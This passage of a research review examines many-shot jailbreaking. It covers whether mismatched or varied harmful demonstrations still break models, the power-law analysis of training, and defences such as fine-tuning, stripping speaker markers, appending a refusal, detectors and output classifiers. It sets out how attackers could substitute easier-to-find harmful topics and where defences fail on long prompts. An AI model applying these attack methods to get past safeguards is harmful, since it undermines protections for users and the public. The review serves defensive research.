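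Dai and Patel's results don't rule out a special effect of very long prompts. They cut each demonstration to 2,000 characters, so 128 demonstrations total at most roughly 64,000 tokens. The jump on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B came between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

### Variety and matching at a fixed length

Kim and colleagues' comparison of mixed and single topics is the main evidence against Anil and colleagues on topic variety, because Dai and Patel did not vary the topics of their harmful demonstrations. The mixed set had no consistent advantage over six single-topic sets of the same total length. On Qwen2.5-14B, all six single-topic sets did better than the mixed set in the longest prompts.

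Kim and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the earlier one because of where the demonstrations came from. They took theirs from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues used newly generated ones. Perhaps demonstrations have their full effect only when they contain harmful material that the target model has not seen before.

However, the single-topic sets were only partly public. Kim and colleagues built them by adding requests from further datasets and having an uncensored model write the answers, whereas the mixed set contained only existing answers. If unfamiliar material is more effective, the comparison favoured the single topics. The single-topic sets also had 804 to 1,022 fairly short demonstrations each, against 512 longer ones in the mixed set. Variety could have helped somewhat, but not enough to make up for these differences.

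The comparison also does not isolate the effect of mismatch with the target. Each success rate covers all 50 targets, so a single-topic prompt may have matched only some of them. Even so, the results for Llama-3.1-70B show that narrow mismatched demonstrations can work. In the longest prompts, three of the six single topics had success rates of 98% or more on the same 50 targets. Two of those topics overlap, but the third is quite distant from both, so hardly any target could have matched all three. Many of the successes must therefore have come from demonstrations on a single other topic, the kind that failed in the deception experiment. The adversarial instruction may have helped.

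Discrimination, the category of demonstrations that failed for Anil and colleagues, also did poorly here. On Llama-3.1-70B, it had a success rate of 43%, while the other five topics had between 78% and 100%. It was also the weakest topic on Qwen2.5-14B and the second weakest on Qwen2.5-7B. Discrimination may be a poor source of demonstrations for requests on other subjects. If so, the narrow prompts in the deception experiment may have failed because Anil and colleagues chose that category, and a different single category might have worked.

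The small standard deviations understate the uncertainty in these rates because all five runs used the same 50 targets. The deviations reflect only changes in the order of the demonstrations. Another 50 targets could give noticeably different rates.

The gain that Zhang and colleagues found is still the best evidence that variety helps at a fixed number of demonstrations, although some of it may come from demonstrations that matched the target's topic. The evidence on matching comes mostly from Anil and colleagues, who found that it helped for most targets and helped modestly on HarmBench. A benefit of that size might not show up in Kim and colleagues' combined rates.

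### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests variety and matching separately. *PANDAS* (2025) came close by searching for the most effective mixture of 12 demonstration topics for each of six target topics, but that search doesn't show how well each topic works alone.

A direct test would pair every category of demonstrations with every category of target, keeping the number of demonstrations and the prompt length fixed. With four categories, this gives 16 single-category conditions, including the one narrow mismatch that Anil and colleagues tested. Four more conditions would use an even mixture of every category except the target's.

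The most informative comparison would be between each mixture and the best of its three categories used alone. If one category did as well as the mixture, its results on the other targets would show why. A generally effective category should succeed on most of them, while one closely related to the original target should succeed on only a few. Matching the target's topic would matter if demonstrations from the target's own category did better than both the mixture and the other single categories.

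Replacing the harmful demonstrations with the same number of harmless ones of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from length. The test would need to leave out any adversarial instruction and cover several context lengths, some well below the model's limit and some close to it.

The harmful demonstrations should also come from one source and have the same form, so that a difference between essays and numbered steps can't explain the result. Dai and Patel found that a model can pick up the form of the demonstrations without complying. When all the demonstrated answers began with the same neutral word, Llama-3.1-8B used it in 87% of its refusals, but Gemma-4-31B almost never did. An opening word is a much smaller feature than a list of steps, so their finding doesn't rule out form as the reason the narrow prompts failed.

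On a model as resistant as GPT-OSS-20B, the probability of a harmful answer would be more informative than the success rate. However, Kim and colleagues object that this probability tends to rise with prompt length whether or not the attack works. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose steadily while the success rate stayed close to zero. Comparing only prompts of equal length would remove most of this problem.

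The experiment would have to cover several current models, because the original result comes from a 2023 model and Kim and colleagues' main models date from 2024. Benign demonstrations lowered compliance on Gemma-4-31B but slightly raised it on GPT-OSS-20B, and the effect of topic could also vary between models, so testing one newer model would not be enough.

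## What the finding means for defences

If demonstrations on other topics can work, developers can't stop the attack by restricting access to examples of the most dangerous material. An attacker who has no good answers about weapons can use answers about fraud or smuggling, which are much easier to find. Screening prompts for demonstrations on the target's topic isn't enough either, because the prompt may not contain any.

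Screening for harm of any kind is still possible, because a mismatched prompt contains as many harmful answers as a matched one. Even a filter for particular topics could weaken the attack, since Anil and colleagues found that the attack worked less well on most targets without matched demonstrations.

Demonstrations on other topics can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, but this limit gives less protection as models become more capable. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

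### Training against the attack

To measure what training does, Anil and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. It falls as the answer becomes more likely. Its average after n demonstrations follows a power law:

negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, and the exponent α sets how fast the model learns from the demonstrations. K is a floor that the curve approaches as n grows. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where C determines the intercept and α determines the slope.

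Suppose that K is zero and training doubles C. An attacker who used to need n demonstrations now needs m, where 2C·m^(−α) = C·n^(−α), so m = 2^(1/α)·n. An attack that took 100 demonstrations would take 400 if α = 0.5 and 1,600 if α = 0.25. Raising C therefore multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by a fixed factor, which may be enough to prevent the attack if the context window is short. Reducing α to zero would stop the model from learning the behaviour however many demonstrations the prompt contained.

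Anil and colleagues tracked these parameters during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the intercept and neither reduced the exponent, which fits the view that alignment training changes the prior.

Anil and colleagues then trained models against the attack itself. In the supervised version, the model learned to give harmless answers after prompts with up to ten demonstrations. In the reinforcement learning version, they used a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts, also with up to ten demonstrations. Tests with up to 30 demonstrations again showed a higher intercept and a largely unchanged exponent, with no significant change in K. In Anthropic's public summary, they wrote that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

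The delay may also be smaller than it looks. Combining the attack with another jailbreak can lower the intercept again. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so an attacker would need fewer extra demonstrations to offset the same increase in C on a larger model.

Anil and colleagues suggest that an effective solution should reduce the exponent or raise K, but K is hard to interpret when answers are long. The formula describes the probability of one particular text, and even a fully compliant model would spread its probability over many possible wordings of the answer. K can therefore be well above zero even if the model never refuses.

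"Many-shot Jailbreaking" reports no power-law fits for mismatched demonstrations, so it is unknown which of the parameters C, α and K a mismatch changes. If it raises C, an attacker can make up for it with a fixed multiple of the usual number of demonstrations. If it lowers α, the multiple needed grows with the length of the attack. If it raises K, no number of demonstrations will make up for it. A developer who can filter out matched demonstrations would therefore only delay an attack in the first two cases, but would permanently weaken it in the third. The success rates for diverse mismatched demonstrations were still rising at the longest prompts, which is compatible with all three.

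### A later result on fine-tuning

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, flattened the slope by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a refusal or a polite answer, and others were ordinary conversations and number-sequence tasks, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

They combined this with input sanitization, in which whoever hosts the model removes the model's special speaker markers from the user's text. An attacker then has to label the speakers another way, so half of the attacks in the training set used invented labels.

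The tests used held-out examples from the two attack datasets in training, one of harmful requests and one of insults, and two further datasets of harmful requests. These are the shares of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the second new set:

| Test set | Original model | Original, markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, markers stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
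| Harmful requests, as in training | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, first new set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, second new set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults, as in training | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

On three of the four sets, adding demonstrations no longer made the fine-tuned model more likely to give the harmful answer. It still did on the fourth set, the harmful requests used in training, but the likelihood rose more slowly.

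Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to the invented labels, without which the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Stripping the markers was also surprisingly effective by itself. On Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues had found that changing the speaker labels barely changed the exponent and seemed, if anything, to strengthen the attack. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a model as small as theirs can't follow unfamiliar labels. If so, stripping markers would protect a larger model less.

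The bigger doubt is whether fine-tuning holds up against longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would start giving harmful answers on the first test set at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the model can process prompts well beyond the projected point of failure. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks might postpone the failure further.

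Neither defence needs to recognise a topic, and the results on the new datasets show that the training carries over to unfamiliar requests. However, the demonstrations and target in each test prompt came from the same dataset. Nobody has shown that the slope also stays flat when the demonstrations exclude the target's topic.

Fine-tuning did little harm to ordinary use. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned new tasks from examples just as well. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and the original scored 7.85, which is not a significant difference. But in side-by-side comparisons of ordinary conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's answer 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. Ackerman and Panickssery think this preference reflects a change of style and that more varied training conversations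 would reduce it.

### Adding text to the prompt

Developers can also add text to a prompt before the model sees it. Anil and colleagues tried two such defences in 2024 against prompts with 205 demonstrations. Placing 20 examples of refusals before the prompt, a method that Wei and colleagues had proposed, reduced the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%. Placing a warning before the prompt and another after it reduced the rate to 2%.

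The warnings name no topic, so they could apply equally well to mismatched demonstrations. The paper is inconsistent about what the test covered. The main text presents the figures as results for deception only, while the appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended rate of 61% is close to the 59% average across the four categories at that length and well below the 73% for deception. Anil and colleagues left the warnings' effect on ordinary use to future work.

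A refusal can work much better at the end of the prompt. Kejia Chen and eight co-authors tested this in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. Their defence adds one harmful request and its refusal after the target query, just before the model answers. The added example is the same for every attack and model. These are the success rates of many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench:

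| Model | No defence | One refusal added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the same example reduced the rate only to 58.0% at the start and to 42.5% in the middle. Position may therefore explain much of the difference between the two 2024 defences. Dai and Patel also found that the last demonstrations had the most influence. The Bayesian formulas for many-shot jailbreaking don't predict these effects of position, because they give a demonstration the same weight wherever it appears.

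Chen and colleagues say these results come from attacks with 32 demonstrations. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the attack success rate for undefended Qwen2.5-7B is 22.0% with 32 demonstrations and reaches 39.5% only with 256, while the rate for undefended Llama-3.1-8B peaks at 63.5% with 64. The undefended figures therefore seem to come from longer attacks. The discrepancy matters little for the defence, which kept the success rate at about 4% or less from 32 to 256 demonstrations.

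The single refusal seems to work across topics. One fixed example on one subject protected against most requests in HarmBench, which covers many kinds of harm. The defence also reduced the success rate of the PANDAS attack, which adapts its mixture of topics to the target, from 68.0% to 4.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal may generalise more readily than compliance. Chen and colleagues argue that alignment training gathers many harmful requests into one compact region of the model's internal representations, so a single refusal is a strong signal. However, they don't break down the results by topic. They also designed the defence after these attacks were published, so an attacker who expects the added refusal might do better.

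Always showing the model a refusal just before it answers only slightly increased how often it refused harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused 9.2% of the harmless requests in one benchmark, compared with 9.0% without the defence, and Qwen2.5-7B went from 1.6% to 3.2% on another. The Llama model's average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and the extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a response.

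### Adding harmless examples only when needed

In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang and colleagues use benign demonstrations as evidence for the safe mode. Adding them to every prompt made models worse at ordinary tasks, so a separate detector first estimates how likely the prompt is to produce harm. The system leaves low-scoring prompts unchanged, can refuse high-scoring ones, and inserts benign demonstrations just before the target query when the score is in between. A small network learns the two thresholds by balancing usefulness on harmless questions against safety on harmful ones.

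These are the results for text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B in the main benchmark, with the model's average score on ordinary tasks:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.08% | 72.1 |
| Examples of refusals | 41.00% | 71.6 |
| Benign demonstrations in every prompt | 36.47% | 70.3 |
| Benign demonstrations with the detector | 24.39% | 71.5 |

The detector probably accounts for much of the improvement. Adding demonstrations to fewer prompts shouldn't by itself make the model safer, so the further drop in the attack success rate from 36.47% to 24.39% most likely comes from outright refusals. Giving safety more weight when setting the thresholds reduced the rate to 22.09%, but the utility score fell to 70.1.

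Benign demonstrations may not help every model, since Dai and Patel found that the effect varied between models and stages of training. A developer would have to check the direction of the effect for each model, and perhaps again after further training.

In principle, this defence doesn't depend on the demonstrations matching the target's topic, because the detector checks the whole prompt for harm. The same detector and thresholds also reduced attack success on two other benchmarks. But Zhang and colleagues say that highly diverse harmful contexts remain a challenge, and diverse prompts were the ones that worked in the deception experiment when no demonstration matched the target's topic.

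Their attacks also used no more than twelve demonstrations. *LongPIBench* (2026) gives a reason to worry about such short tests, although it studied a different attack, prompt injection. In that attack, someone hides instructions in a document the model is asked to process. Defences that worked on short inputs mostly failed on long ones, where the attack success rate often reached 100%. Detectors also had trouble telling injected prompts from harmless long text.

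### Judging the answer

A classifier that reads only the model's answer does not need to recognise demonstrations. Instructions for making a weapon look much the same whether the model wrote them after 200 demonstrations about weapons or 200 about fraud, so using demonstrations on a different topic gives an attacker no advantage against this kind of classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with an output classifier, which checks the answer as the model produces it and can block it. The paper lists many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that this mitigates. A second classifier reads only the input and tries to catch attempts to get around the first, for instance by having the model disguise its answer. The system's developers write a "constitution" that defines harmful and permissible categories of content, then use it to generate synthetic training data.

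Output classifiers are most promising for the dangerous technical requests that first made topic mismatch a concern, and less promising for deception, where the mismatched attack worked best. A classifier trained to catch weapons instructions may let a fake review through, and a fake review is also harder to recognise, because it can look like an honest one.

The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), adds exchange classifiers, which consider the request and answer together, and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Outside testers, including the UK and US governments' AI institutes, tried to break versions of the system.

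More context can help a classifier understand an ambiguous answer, but it may also expose the classifier to the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues found that the internal representation of a harmful query drifts, so a probe trained on short prompts might miss the same query at the end of a long one. Testing both components on long mismatched prompts would show whether either problem occurs.

### Current models

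Developers now combine several of these defences. OpenAI says it protects GPT-6 Astra with trained refusals, classifiers around the model and later detection of misuse. For GPT-5.6, the company had added classifiers that check activations for signs of cyber abuse. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI also reports that Astra is more robust over longer sequences of messages and actions.

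A high overall refusal rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how quickly a model's resistance weakens as demonstrations accumulate, and a many-shot attack can put all of them in a single prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection but none specifically on many-shot attacks.

Zhang and colleagues tested text attacks on fairly recent models. With twelve harmful demonstrations, the attacks succeeded 46.89% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 50.51% on Gemini-3.5, up from 10.81% and 19.29% with none. The attacks also use adversarial changes to the text, which make them stronger than plain many-shot jailbreaking, and the results predate OpenAI's new robustness training for Astra. There appear to be no public results on how the newest models respond to hundreds of demonstrations, whether or not their topics match the target's.
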